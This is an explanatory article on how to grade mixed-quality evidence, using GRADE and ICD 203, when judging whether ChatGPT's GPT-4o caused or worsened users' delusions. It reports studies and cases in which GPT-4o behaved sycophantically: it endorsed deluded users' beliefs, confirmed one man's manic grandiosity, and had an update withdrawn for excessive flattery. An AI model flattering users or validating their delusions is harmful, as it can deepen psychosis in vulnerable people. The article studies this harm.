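# How to grade mixed-quality evidence when judging whether an AI model causes harm

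## What it means to say that a model caused harm

OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and gave it a new language model, GPT-4o, in May 2024. Since then, psychiatrists, relatives and journalists have described users who developed delusions, meaning false beliefs that evidence does not shift, during long conversations with it. The press calls this "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis. The Human Line Project, which collects such accounts, had documented almost 300 across chatbots by the time *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) appeared.

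To judge whether ChatGPT, and GPT-4o in particular, caused or worsened delusions in some users, safety teams and regulators have to combine evidence from lawsuits, company disclosures, case reports and randomised trials. These sources vary widely in quality, and several of them often describe the same events.

### Four claims in one question

The question bundles four claims, and good evidence for one may be worth little for another.

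1. The model produces the harmful behaviour. GPT-4o, for instance, tells deluded users that they are right.
2. That behaviour can harm some people. Lawyers and epidemiologists call this general causation.
3. The model harmed one particular person, which is specific causation.
4. The model harms people at a given rate, say so many per million users.

Researchers can check the behaviour claim without any patients. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had reported psychological harm. The researchers gave a model each stretch up to one of the user's messages, and had a second language model score the reply. Four of the 16 behaviours they scored make up a "delusional" category, which includes endorsing the user's delusion, and GPT-4o showed these in 50.3% of the replies tested for them. The team picked these conversations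 because they had already gone wrong, so the rate does not measure how often GPT-4o does this in ordinary use.

The vocabulary of general causation comes from court cases about toxic substances. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) separates whether an agent can cause a disease from whether it did so in one individual. *Differential Etiology* (Sanders, Faigman and colleagues) explains that a plaintiff has to prove both. Toxicology and epidemiology both provide evidence on causation. According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), toxicologists control the dose and look for a mechanism, mostly in animals and cells, while epidemiologists study people but usually cannot control what those people take in.

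Like a laboratory toxicology experiment, *DelusionEval* is controlled and repeatable but involves no people who could be harmed. The same is true of the formal model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Its simulated user revises beliefs by the ideal rules of probability but can still spiral into a false belief if the chatbot is sycophantic, meaning that it agrees and flatters. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the spiralling but does not end it. This result makes general causation more plausible, although it doesn't come from observing anyone become deluded.

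A claim of specific causation needs facts about a particular person. Østergaard (2026), in *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference*, describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became manic and convinced that he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT kept confirming the idea. Østergaard thinks the case supports the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. A narrative review, *Characterizing the spiral*, holds that no reported case has established a causal relationship. Both positions are tenable, because the case is good evidence of what happened but doesn't show how those eight weeks would have gone without ChatGPT. The man might have become manic anyway, since the twenties are a common age for a first manic episode.

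One proven instance of specific causation would be enough to establish general causation, because it would show that the model can cause the harm. But single instances are so hard to prove that people usually reason in the other direction, from groups to individuals.

Rates are even harder to establish. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. They classed 28 of them (0.013%) as having psychosis that chatbot use had worsened. They add that this "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a psychotic or manic emergency. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* converts OpenAI's percentage to 560,000 people.

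It is doubtful that the two figures converge. One is a share of psychiatric patients and depends on how raters read clinicians' notes. The other, from OpenAI, is a share of all users and includes everyone with signs of illness, whether or not ChatGPT played any part. To get a rate of harm, one would have to subtract the users who would have shown those signs anyway, and OpenAI's figure still includes them.

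### What would have happened otherwise

Any causal claim rests on a comparison between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person or group without the model, or with a different version of it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a cause of a disease event as something that came before it and without which, other conditions being fixed, the event would not have occurred, or would have occurred later. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on the same idea. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains the theory and its problems. Lewis also allowed for causes that only make their effects much more probable than they would otherwise have been.

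Psychiatry needs that allowance, since nobody can know that a given man would have stayed well. Write *p*₁ for his chance of becoming deluded with the chatbot and *p*₀ for his chance without it. The effect is *p*₁ − *p*₀, and the difficulty is that he lives through only one of the two conditions. (Courts have a formula for turning group versions of these numbers into a probability about one plaintiff, which belongs with lawsuits.)

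Three imaginary users show what the definition does and where it strains.

In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, describes a person developing schizophrenia who comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. This person would probably have developed schizophrenia without the chatbot, in which case the chatbot did not cause the illness. It may well have caused something else, such as the theme of the delusion, a more severe episode or a reckless act. Whether it caused each of these depends on whether that outcome would have happened without it.

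This is why "cause" and "worsen" have to be judged separately. Torous and two colleagues call a chatbot a catalyst when it sets off psychosis in someone with no history of it, and an amplifier when it aggravates existing symptoms. It can also be a co-author, developing a harmful story with the user, or the object of the delusion. Bergson and colleagues sorted their 28 patients this way and found 18 amplifiers, six objects and three catalysts; one patient fitted no category. Taken at face value, these counts support "worsen" much better than "cause". But 17 of the 28 were in their first psychotic episode, when it is hardest to tell an early symptom from a new illness, and the researchers say their design cannot establish causation. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, said in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that chatbots could worsen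 psychosis in people at high risk or in its early stages.

"Would have fallen ill anyway" can also describe a case where the model did cause the illness, but a back-up cause would soon have produced it. In a standard example from philosophy, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Likewise, a chatbot might trigger an episode that a divorce was about to trigger anyway. A regulator can accept calling that "no effect", because removing the chatbot would not have spared anyone, but a court hearing a single plaintiff's case may not want to.

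Now suppose the user would have fallen ill a year later without the chatbot. By Rothman and Greenland's definition, the chatbot is still a cause, and the user has lost a year of health. In ordinary speech, people are less consistent about whether changing when something happens counts as causing it. Few people would say that December rain caused a forest fire because it delayed the fire from January to February. If researchers followed a large group of such users and a matching group without chatbots for six months, they would find more illness among the chatbot users. After two years, the same number of people in each group would have fallen ill, and the harm would seem to have disappeared. A claim about harm should therefore include the period it covers.

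The last user became psychotic only because long chatbot sessions, lost sleep and a stimulant coincided. If any one of the three had been missing, she would have stayed well. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar real case, the psychosis of a 26-year-old woman who had been using a chatbot heavily, sleeping little and taking a prescribed stimulant. In the imaginary case, each of the three factors is fully a cause, so it makes no sense to ask what percentage of the illness the chatbot caused.

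The shares of harm attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, as Rothman and Greenland show with invented cancer rates. In their example, the number of cases per 100,000 person-years is one among people who neither smoke nor drink, three among those who only drink, four among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. In that last group, giving up smoking would prevent nine of the 12 cases, or 75%, and giving up drinking would prevent eight, or 67%. Either change alone would prevent some of the same cases, so those cases count toward both shares. An expert witness who argued that lost sleep explains 80% of a psychosis, leaving only 20% for the chatbot, would be wrongly assuming that the shares must add up to 100%.

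Lost sleep may not be a cause of mania separate from the chatbot. Torous describes people who stay up all night with a chatbot. If the chatbot kept a user awake, she would have slept without it, so an analysis that controls for sleep would remove part of the harm it is meant to measure. Causation can also run the other way, because mania itself reduces sleep and could drive someone to type to a chatbot until morning.

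### Cause, blame and liability

Whether OpenAI did anything wrong is a separate question. A doctor who prescribed the stimulant would be as much a cause of the imaginary user's psychosis as the chatbot, and might have done nothing wrong in prescribing it. A developer can also release a model carelessly without harming a particular plaintiff.

People easily confuse cause with blame. Suppose a gardener and the Queen both fail to water someone's flowers, and the flowers die. Either could have saved them, but most people name only the gardener as the cause, because watering them was his job. Philosophers disagree about whether that preference is part of causation or only part of how people talk about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When grading evidence, it is cleaner to find out what made a difference before asking whose job it was to prevent the harm.

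Foreseeability depends on what a developer knew, or should have known, at the time. Østergaard asked in a 2023 article whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis, and OpenAI published an account of GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025. If one user fell ill in March 2025 and another in June, their illnesses could have the same causes, but OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance of the risk in the second case.

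To establish legal liability, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's conduct, and also that the connection was close enough to count, which American lawyers call proximate cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* separates the question of which conditions were causally relevant from the question of on what grounds the law limits responsibility. *Proximate Cause Explained* reviews an old dispute over whether proximate cause is a matter of fact. Formalists think it is, while realists regard it as a disguised judgement about responsibility. Either way, a verdict is a poor measure of specific causation, because a jury can accept that the injury would not have happened without the chatbot and still find for the company because the injury was too remote.

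### Compared with what?

The description "without the model" is incomplete until someone says what takes the model's place. Suppose Suzy, who is allergic to coconut, steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill. Stealing the cake made her ill compared with leaving the shop empty-handed, but not compared with buying and eating it. Some philosophers conclude that a causal claim has four parts: a cause, an alternative to that cause, an outcome and an alternative to that outcome.

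GPT-4o can be compared with at least three alternatives: no chatbot, another version of the model, or a search engine. On the conversations in *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues measured behaviour in the "delusional" category at 50.3% for GPT-4o, 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6% for the much later GPT-5.4. GPT-4o was therefore 18 percentage points worse in that category than the older model and 35 points worse than the later one. Only the older model is a fair comparison for judging what OpenAI should have released in 2024, because GPT-5.4 did not yet exist.

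Comparing versions, though, misses any harm that they share. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT in one experiment often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, even though GPT-5 did better than the free product. If every version harms some users, comparing them will understate the harm each one does.

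People would still find material for delusions without chatbots. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that people with psychosis have long worked books, films, music and new technology into their beliefs. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* reports that many people in a first episode of psychosis already type their suspicions into search engines. A search engine is therefore a demanding comparison for a chatbot, and probably a realistic one. A chatbot adds personal replies, which can agree with the user at any hour and for weeks.

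The right comparison depends on the decision. A legislature thinking of barring minors from chatbots needs to know what those minors would do instead. A company choosing which model to serve needs to know how the versions differ in the harm they cause.

Much of the evidence against GPT-4o in particular includes no comparison. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), a study of 19 users who reported harm, 81.0% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. Interpreting those figures requires knowing what share of all ChatGPT conversations GPT-4o handled in those months, and the researchers say they have too little data to separate the two models. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases date from after GPT-4o's release, but that period covers 23 of the study's 40 months, more people were using chatbots by then, and the records name ChatGPT in only 15 cases.

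### The evidence and two ways to grade it

Case reports are accounts by a clinician, the person affected or a relative of harm to one person after using a model. They are detailed but have no comparison group. Many reach the public through the press, with little documentation. In Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health*, the psychiatrist Alexandre Hudon writes that his team found 71 news articles about 36 cases, and that only one case came with formal clinical or police records. With about two articles per case, a careless reader could also count the same person twice.

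Lawsuits begin as one side's allegations, but they can later uncover chat logs and internal documents that no researcher could obtain. Company disclosures are what a developer publishes or files about its own model, such as usage figures and incident reports. Only the developer has data on all its users, and it chooses what to count and release.

Trials randomly assign people to use one model, another model or none, so the groups differ only by chance at the start. They come closest to observing the counterfactual, but nobody can ethically assign people at risk of psychosis to a chatbot expecting it to feed their delusions. Trials therefore tend to measure milder outcomes in healthier people. Tests of model behaviour such as *DelusionEval* do not randomise people and are a separate kind of experiment.

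Two established systems can help with mixed-quality evidence. One is GRADE, which medical guideline panels use to rate the certainty of a whole body of evidence about one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Panels start with a rating based on the design of the studies, then adjust it for stated reasons.

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) sets standards for written analysis in US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to state how likely a claim is, using words tied to percentages, and to state separately how confident they are in the basis for that judgement.

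GRADE suits studies whose methods anyone can read and whose errors are mostly honest. It can allow for unpublished studies, but it is little help with a source that has a stake in the answer and may withhold information or mislead, such as a plaintiff's lawyer or the company being sued. Intelligence analysts often work with partial and deceptive sources, and ICD 203 requires them to describe the quality of those sources, but it has no rule for weighing a trial against many case reports. GRADE can be used to assess whether GPT-4o can cause delusions once there are enough studies of people. Deciding whether it caused delusions in one plaintiff is closer to an intelligence judgement when her lawyers hold the chat logs and OpenAI holds the usage data.

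## Certainty of evidence: how GRADE rates it and where the ratings fail

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), lists the World Health Organization (WHO) among the bodies that regard it as best practice. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research, has also adopted it. Over 20 years, GRADE's developers published so many papers that the guidance became disorganised and partly out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) introduces a seven-part BMJ series that restates the essentials as Core GRADE. The rules below come from that series, except where an older version of GRADE differs.

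GRADE suits any exposure whose effect on people researchers can estimate, so it can be used for chatbots as well as treatments. Reviewers can rate the evidence that chatbots cause delusions as they would rate the evidence that a drug causes a side effect.

### Fixing the question

A panel starts by writing a precise question. *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, 2025) breaks a question into a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO). "Does ChatGPT cause psychosis?" is too vague to rate. The panel could ask instead whether, among adults who use ChatGPT for more than an hour a day, GPT-4o leads to more new delusions within six months than GPT-5 does. The panel rates the evidence for each outcome separately, so it can rate the evidence about one model high for loneliness and very low for delusions.

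The panel also has to choose a threshold. In GRADE, certainty means how sure the panel is that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a stated range. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds: no effect at all, and the smallest difference that patients would consider important. The choice can change the rating. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. (A confidence interval is the range within which the true effect plausibly lies, and is unrelated to confidence in ICD 203.) The whole interval is above zero, so a panel can be sure of some benefit. If the panel decides that the drugs must prevent at least ten deaths per 1,000 for the benefit to be important, the interval includes unimportant effects, and the rating drops by a level.

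Core GRADE is designed around the patient's point of view, which doesn't suit a regulator well. If a model caused one extra case of psychosis per 10,000 users, many individuals would accept that risk, but there would be 10,000 extra cases among 100 million users. A regulator should either set a much lower threshold than a patient would or set the threshold at zero effect.

Guyatt and colleagues attach standard wording to each level. Adapted to a harm, with no effect as the threshold, it runs like this:

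| Certainty | Wording |
|---|---|
| High | The model causes the harm |
| Moderate | The model likely causes the harm |
| Low | The model may cause the harm |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the model causes the harm |

"Likely" marks a level of certainty here and has no percentage attached, whereas ICD 203 does attach one. "May" doesn't mean that the model is safe.

### Where a rating starts and what lowers it

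Trials start at high certainty. Observational studies start at low, because people who choose to use something often differ from people who don't, and statistical adjustment rarely removes every difference. The two most common observational designs are the cohort study, which follows users and non-users to see who falls ill, and the case-control study, which starts with ill and healthy people and looks back at what they used. A panel then considers five grounds for downgrading, each of which usually lowers the rating by one level.

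Risk of bias covers flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) advises panels to class each study as at low or high risk of bias, then check which class contributes most to the pooled result. If high-risk studies carry more than about 55% to 65% of the statistical weight, the panel normally downgrades the evidence. If there is plenty of low-risk evidence and its result differs from that of the high-risk studies, the panel uses only the low-risk evidence. In one review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, high-risk trials suggested that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 4.4 days, while low-risk trials suggested one day. The reviewers used the one-day figure and did not downgrade.

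In a trial that compares a chatbot with no chatbot, participants know which group they are in, which can bias what they report about their own minds. If the trial compares two versions of a model, researchers can hide which one each participant is using, at least until someone recognises the style. The clinician who checks participants for delusions need not know who used what. Dropouts are harder to deal with, because a participant who is becoming psychotic may be the one who stops answering. In observational studies, people also remember their hours of use poorly. Downgrading an observational study for any of these problems takes its rating from low to very low.

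Inconsistency means that studies disagree and nobody can explain why. To judge it, Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 3*, look at how far apart the estimates are, whether their confidence intervals overlap, and whether they fall on opposite sides of the panel's threshold. Inconsistency lowers the rating by one level, and they consider a two-level downgrade so unusual that panels need not worry about it. In their example, 12 of 13 studies found that a local anaesthetic reduced pain after knee surgery, but the size of the reduction varied widely. A panel asking whether the anaesthetic works at all would not downgrade, but one asking whether it reduces pain by at least ten points out of 100 would, because five of the studies fell short of that.

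Before they see the results, reviewers should predict which groups will differ and in which direction, ideally making no more than three predictions. For chatbots, two sensible predictions are that harm will be greater in people with a history of psychosis and that it will be greater with more sycophantic models. A single trial that randomly assigns people to two models tests the second prediction far better than two separate trials of one model each, because the separate trials would also differ in their participants and methods.

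Imprecision is uncertainty due to chance. If the confidence interval crosses the threshold, the panel downgrades by one level, or by two if the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm. One review compared a reduced dose of corticosteroids with the standard dose in patients with vasculitis, or inflammation of the blood vessels. The estimate was 21 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more, so Guyatt and colleagues would downgrade by two levels.

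Small studies with dramatic results need extra care, because later studies often fail to repeat them. Guyatt and colleagues compare the total number of participants with the number that one properly planned trial would need, and suggest 400 per group as a rule of thumb for outcomes measured on a scale. Rare harms require far more participants. If none of 1,000 chatbot users in a trial becomes psychotic, the true rate could still be about three per 1,000, which is 30 times the rate in the example of one extra case per 10,000.

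Publication bias arises when researchers or sponsors hold back unwelcome results. Guyatt and colleagues cite 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they had been positive. A panel lowers its certainty rating if it strongly suspects publication bias, for instance when all the studies are small and industry funded most of them.

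Researchers could count the missing antidepressant trials only because a regulator had a list of every trial. No comparable list exists of the experiments AI companies run on their users, so a panel can't work out how many are missing. A company has reason to withhold a study that shows harm, while an academic who finds no harm may struggle to get published. These pressures bias the published record in opposite directions, but there is little reason to expect them to cancel out.

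### Indirectness, and models that change

Indirectness, the remaining ground for downgrading, will probably lower ratings of evidence about AI models the most. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mismatch between the panel's question and the available studies, which can occur in any part of the question. Modest differences between the people studied and the people of interest usually don't justify a downgrade, because relative effects seldom vary much between groups. A mismatch that would probably change the effect lowers the rating by one level, and sometimes by two when the studies measured a substitute for the outcome that matters.

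Kidney disease illustrates the difference between losing one level and losing two. It disturbs the body's calcium and phosphate, which can eventually lead to broken bones. A trial that shows only that a drug improves calcium and phosphate readings is weak evidence about fractures, so it loses two levels. Bone density predicts fractures better, so a trial that measured it might lose only one. A trial in which people grow more convinced of a false belief after 20 minutes with a chatbot is probably closer to the calcium and phosphate trial, because most people who become surer of a false belief don't go on to have a delusion.

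A study can also use the wrong comparison. Guyatt and colleagues describe an analysis of 49 multiple myeloma trials in which seven began enrolling patients after another trial had shown a better treatment than the one given to their control group. Drug companies were the main funders of all seven. An AI company could make a new model look safe in the same way, by comparing it with the most sycophantic model it has released.

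AI models change faster than researchers can study them. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and withdrew it within days because it was too flattering. A six-month study could not have followed users on that version. Guideline panels for diabetes glucose monitors have a similar problem because the sensors keep improving. They have alternated between excluding studies of obsolete devices and including them at a lower rating.

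Whether a study of an old model version counts as indirect evidence depends on the question. A 2025 study of GPT-4o is direct evidence for a regulator who wants to know whether GPT-4o harmed people that year, even if that version is no longer available. The same study is indirect evidence for a company deciding whether its current model is safe. If the studies cover both old and new versions and their results differ, the problem is inconsistency, and the difference in version may explain it. The panel has to guess whether a result carries over to the new version only when there are no data on that version.

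Laboratory tests can inform that guess. In 2020 and 2021, trials showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19, and WHO recommended them. Then the omicron variants became dominant, and the antibodies neutralised them poorly in the laboratory. A WHO panel had no trials in patients with the new variants, but given the laboratory results it judged the earlier trials to be very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the antibodies. Tests of model behaviour can be used in the same way. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o showed behaviour in the "delusional" category about three times as often as GPT-5.4. With a gap that large, a panel should hesitate to apply a study of harm from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4.

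A model can also change while keeping the same name. Guyatt and colleagues downgrade trials that describe an intervention, such as cardiac rehabilitation, too vaguely for anyone to repeat it. A study of "ChatGPT" has the same defect if it doesn't record the exact version, the company's hidden instructions to the model, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations.

### What raises a rating

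A panel can rate evidence from good observational studies above low certainty. Core GRADE has two grounds for doing so, and the panel considers either only if it has not already downgraded the studies for risk of bias. If the exposure more than doubles the risk, or more than halves it, the panel can add one level. If it multiplies the risk by more than five, or cuts it to less than a fifth, the panel can add two. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of cot death, which was about 4.5 times as common among babies who slept on their fronts, a large enough difference to add one level.

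The reasoning behind this rule goes back to an argument that Jerome Cornfield and colleagues made about smoking in 1959. Suppose that an exposure does nothing, but that some hidden trait multiplies the risk of the disease by *k*. A share *a* of exposed people have the trait, and a smaller share *b* of unexposed people. The exposed group will then appear to have a higher risk, by a factor of

(1 + *a*(*k* − 1)) / (1 + *b*(*k* − 1)).

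This factor cannot exceed either *k* or *a*/*b*. To create a false fivefold risk, the trait would have to raise the risk at least fivefold itself and be at least five times as common among exposed people as among unexposed people. Such traits are rare in medicine, and researchers would usually have noticed them.

Early symptoms are an obvious possible confounder in studies of chatbots and psychosis. Someone in the early stages of psychosis may already be suspicious, sleepless and cut off from friends, and may turn to a chatbot for those reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that early symptoms multiply the risk of a full episode by 20, and that 10% of heavy users have them compared with 2% of other people. Heavy users would then have 2.1 times the risk even if the chatbot did nothing. Confounding alone would take the result past GRADE's first threshold for upgrading evidence, a doubling of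 the risk. Panels should therefore be slow to upgrade at that threshold unless the researchers checked people for early symptoms before they started using the chatbot.

The other reason to rate evidence up in Core GRADE is a dose-response gradient, in which more exposure goes with more harm. It generally adds one level. It can mislead when something else rises along with the dose. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, since heavier smokers also drank more coffee. A link between harm and hours spent with a chatbot could mislead in the same way, and mania can also increase those hours. A trial that randomly assigned people to different daily limits would avoid both problems.

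Older GRADE guidance gives a third reason to upgrade evidence, which is that any remaining confounding would have hidden the effect rather than created it. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* still lists this reason. Suppose psychiatrists told patients with a history of psychosis to avoid chatbots, and most obeyed. Chatbot users would then start out healthier than non-users, so if they still became psychotic more often, the true effect would be larger than it looked. Core GRADE no longer treats this as a reason to upgrade, but it still has panels not downgrade for a bias that would have worked against the result.

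### How GRADE treats case reports

Guyatt and colleagues start case series, meaning studies of several patients with no comparison group, at low certainty. They almost always downgrade them to very low because everyone in the series had the exposure, which leaves no counterfactual. A single case report can hardly be rated higher.

GRADE makes one exception to the need for a comparison group, for harms that people almost never suffer without the exposure. In a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 1.64 per 1,000 were hospitalized with intestinal bleeding within 30 days, and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. People who haven't had a colonoscopy almost never suffer either in any given month, so the study provides high certainty without a comparison group.

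Delusions don't qualify, because people develop them without chatbots. A narrower outcome might, such as stopping medication on a chatbot's advice, which only chatbot users can do. A company that searched its logs properly therefore wouldn't need a control group to establish how often its model gives that advice. Finding out whether those users would have stopped their medication anyway would still require a comparison.

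### Raters who disagree

The most common complaint about GRADE is that two people can apply it to the same studies and reach different ratings. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013) tested this in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence* with 10 research methods students and 15 members of the GRADE working group. After two training exercises, each person rated the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. The reliability between two raters (where 1 is perfect) was 0.31 for the students and 0.27 for the members when they used general impressions. With GRADE, it rose to 0.66 for the students and 0.72 for the members.

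Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) had less success in *From the Trenches*, where pairs of experienced reviewers applied GRADE to three of their own centre's reviews. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the overall rating, kappa was 0.44 in one review and 0.18 in another. They could not calculate it for the third, where the raters agreed 58% of the time. The reviewers had the most trouble rating imprecision, partly because many comparisons had no pooled estimate and the reviewers had no agreed threshold.

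The two results may be compatible. Mustafa's team used trained raters and quantitative syntheses. *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence varies with the complexity* (Berkman, Lohr and colleagues, 2013) tested a closely related US system and found that its instructions seemed adequate for straightforward sets of trials, but that experienced reviewers could differ greatly over complex evidence, especially when it mixed trials with observational studies. Evidence about chatbots is complex, so Hartling's figures are probably the better guide to what a safety team should expect. More encouragingly, raters in *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a review of reviews, reached an average kappa of 0.75 with GRADE, although one pair reached only 0.5.

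Defenders of GRADE reply that people disagree about evidence anyway, and that GRADE at least requires them to record their reasons. If one rater downgrades for indirectness and another doesn't, they can argue about that. The reply is fair, and Mustafa's comparison with unaided impressions supports it.

A deeper worry is that GRADE's own advice leaves room for bias. A reader wrote to the Core GRADE team about a single small trial whose rating seemed too generous. The team answered, on Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* page of frequently asked questions, that ratings should reflect the "educated, thoughtful gestalts of the people making the ratings". If the rating feels too high, the rater should look again for reasons to lower it, and may take off three levels for imprecision. This guards against applying rules blindly when the raters are disinterested experts, but it also lets a company rating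 its own model, or a campaigner rating someone else's, work backwards from the answer they want. Panels can limit this bias by publishing their question and thresholds before they see the results, and by having two people rate the evidence separately.

### Ratings as forecasts

In *The predictive validity of quality of evidence grades for the stability of effect estimates was low*, Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues (2015) tested whether estimates with high ratings survive later research better than those with low ones, as they should. They took Cochrane estimates that had high ratings and prepared 160 documents from them, many containing only the part of the evidence that an earlier reviewer would have seen. Professional reviewers rated each document, and the team then compared its estimate with the final one.

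The ratings were only slightly better than chance at separating estimates that held from those that didn't. They scored 0.56 to 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Estimates with high ratings held less often than a survey of people who use such ratings had suggested, and those with low ratings held more often.

GRADE's supporters can reply that the test used an outdated definition of the levels. In 2012, Hartling and colleagues described the levels as expressing how unlikely future research was to change the estimate. In Core GRADE, they express certainty about which side of a threshold the true effect lies on. A later study might lower the estimate from a doubled risk to a 40% increase, and a panel that had rated its certainty in "some harm" would still be right.

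The new definition answers part of the criticism, but it is harder to test than the old one because nobody observes the true effect directly. It would also be surprising if ratings that barely predict stability were excellent guides to the truth. Gartlehner's team used the related US system that Berkman tested, and thinned-out sets of trials rather than observational studies, so their result may not carry over exactly. Still, it is a good reason not to treat "low" as a forecast that the next study will overturn the finding.

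### Rare harms and the low starting point

Many critics object that observational studies start at low, two levels below trials, even when a trial is impossible. *Rating the quality of a body of evidence* points out that trials are not feasible or appropriate for many interventions on whole populations. Trials can also be infeasible when a harm is rare. A trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from one case per 10,000 people to two. The best evidence anyone ever gets on such a harm may therefore start at low.

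Hartling and colleagues also objected that GRADE puts very different designs into one class. A study that follows people forward in time and adjusts for the main confounders starts at the same level as one that only measures a group before and after.

The official remedy is a tool called ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions). Schünemann, Cuello and colleagues explain in *GRADE guidelines* how to use it within GRADE. The reviewer treats an observational study as an attempt at a randomised trial, lists the confounders that matter, and judges the study in seven areas, including confounding. Because the tool already accounts for the lack of randomisation, the study can start at high certainty.

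Observational evidence assessed with ROBINS-I starts at high, but most studies lose two levels for confounding and end at low, where they would have started under the standard rule. Guyatt and colleagues expect the two approaches to give the same final rating, and they report that teams find ROBINS-I slow and often misuse it. ROBINS-I is most useful for the unusual study in which people had little say over their exposure. Suppose a company moved its users to a new model country by country, on dates it chose for technical reasons. A user's mental health would not have affected which model she got, so a comparison of countries before and after the switch might keep a moderate or even a high rating. Under the standard rule, it would start at low and need a large effect to rise.

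### Smoking and lung cancer

Almost everyone accepts that smoking causes lung cancer, although no trial ever assigned people to smoke, and critics often ask how GRADE would have rated the evidence. In an early British study, published by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in 1950, all but 2 of 649 men with lung cancer had smoked, compared with all but 27 of 649 men with other diseases. The odds of being a smoker were about 14 times as high among the men with cancer, with a confidence interval from roughly 3 to 59.

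On this study alone, a panel in 1950 could have rated the evidence very low or moderate, depending on how it judged the risk of bias. The researchers asked people about smoking after they had fallen ill, and the interviewers often knew the diagnosis. If the panel had judged that a serious risk of bias, it would have rated the study very low and would not have considered upgrading it. A good argument against that judgement was that some patients whom the interviewers believed to have lung cancer turned out not to have it, and their smoking habits resembled those of the comparison group. A panel convinced by this could have upgraded the study once, because the interval lies entirely above two, but not twice, because it includes values below five.

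Doll and Hill then asked British doctors about their smoking and waited. By 1956, lung cancer was killing 0.07 per 1,000 non-smoking men a year, 0.47 per 1,000 light smokers, 0.86 per 1,000 medium smokers and 1.66 per 1,000 heavy smokers. By 1964, when the US Surgeon General reviewed the subject, seven cohort studies and 29 case-control studies were available, and the average smoker's risk was nine or ten times a non-smoker's. Rated with no effect as the threshold, that evidence goes through GRADE like this:

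| Step | Judgement | Rating so far |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Observational studies only | Low |
| Risk of bias | Cohorts recorded smoking before illness; no downgrade | Low |
| Inconsistency | Studies agree that the risk is much higher; no downgrade | Low |
| Indirectness | Ordinary smokers and the disease itself; no downgrade | Low |
| Imprecision | Many deaths, and estimates far from no effect; no downgrade | Low |
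| Publication bias | No sign of it; no downgrade | Low |
| Large effect | Risk more than five times as high; up two levels | High |
| Dose-response | Clear, but the rating is already at the top | High |

The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might make people both want to smoke and develop lung cancer. By Cornfield's argument, such a gene could explain a ninefold risk only if it were at least nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers and multiplied the risk of cancer by at least nine, and nobody had evidence of a gene like that.

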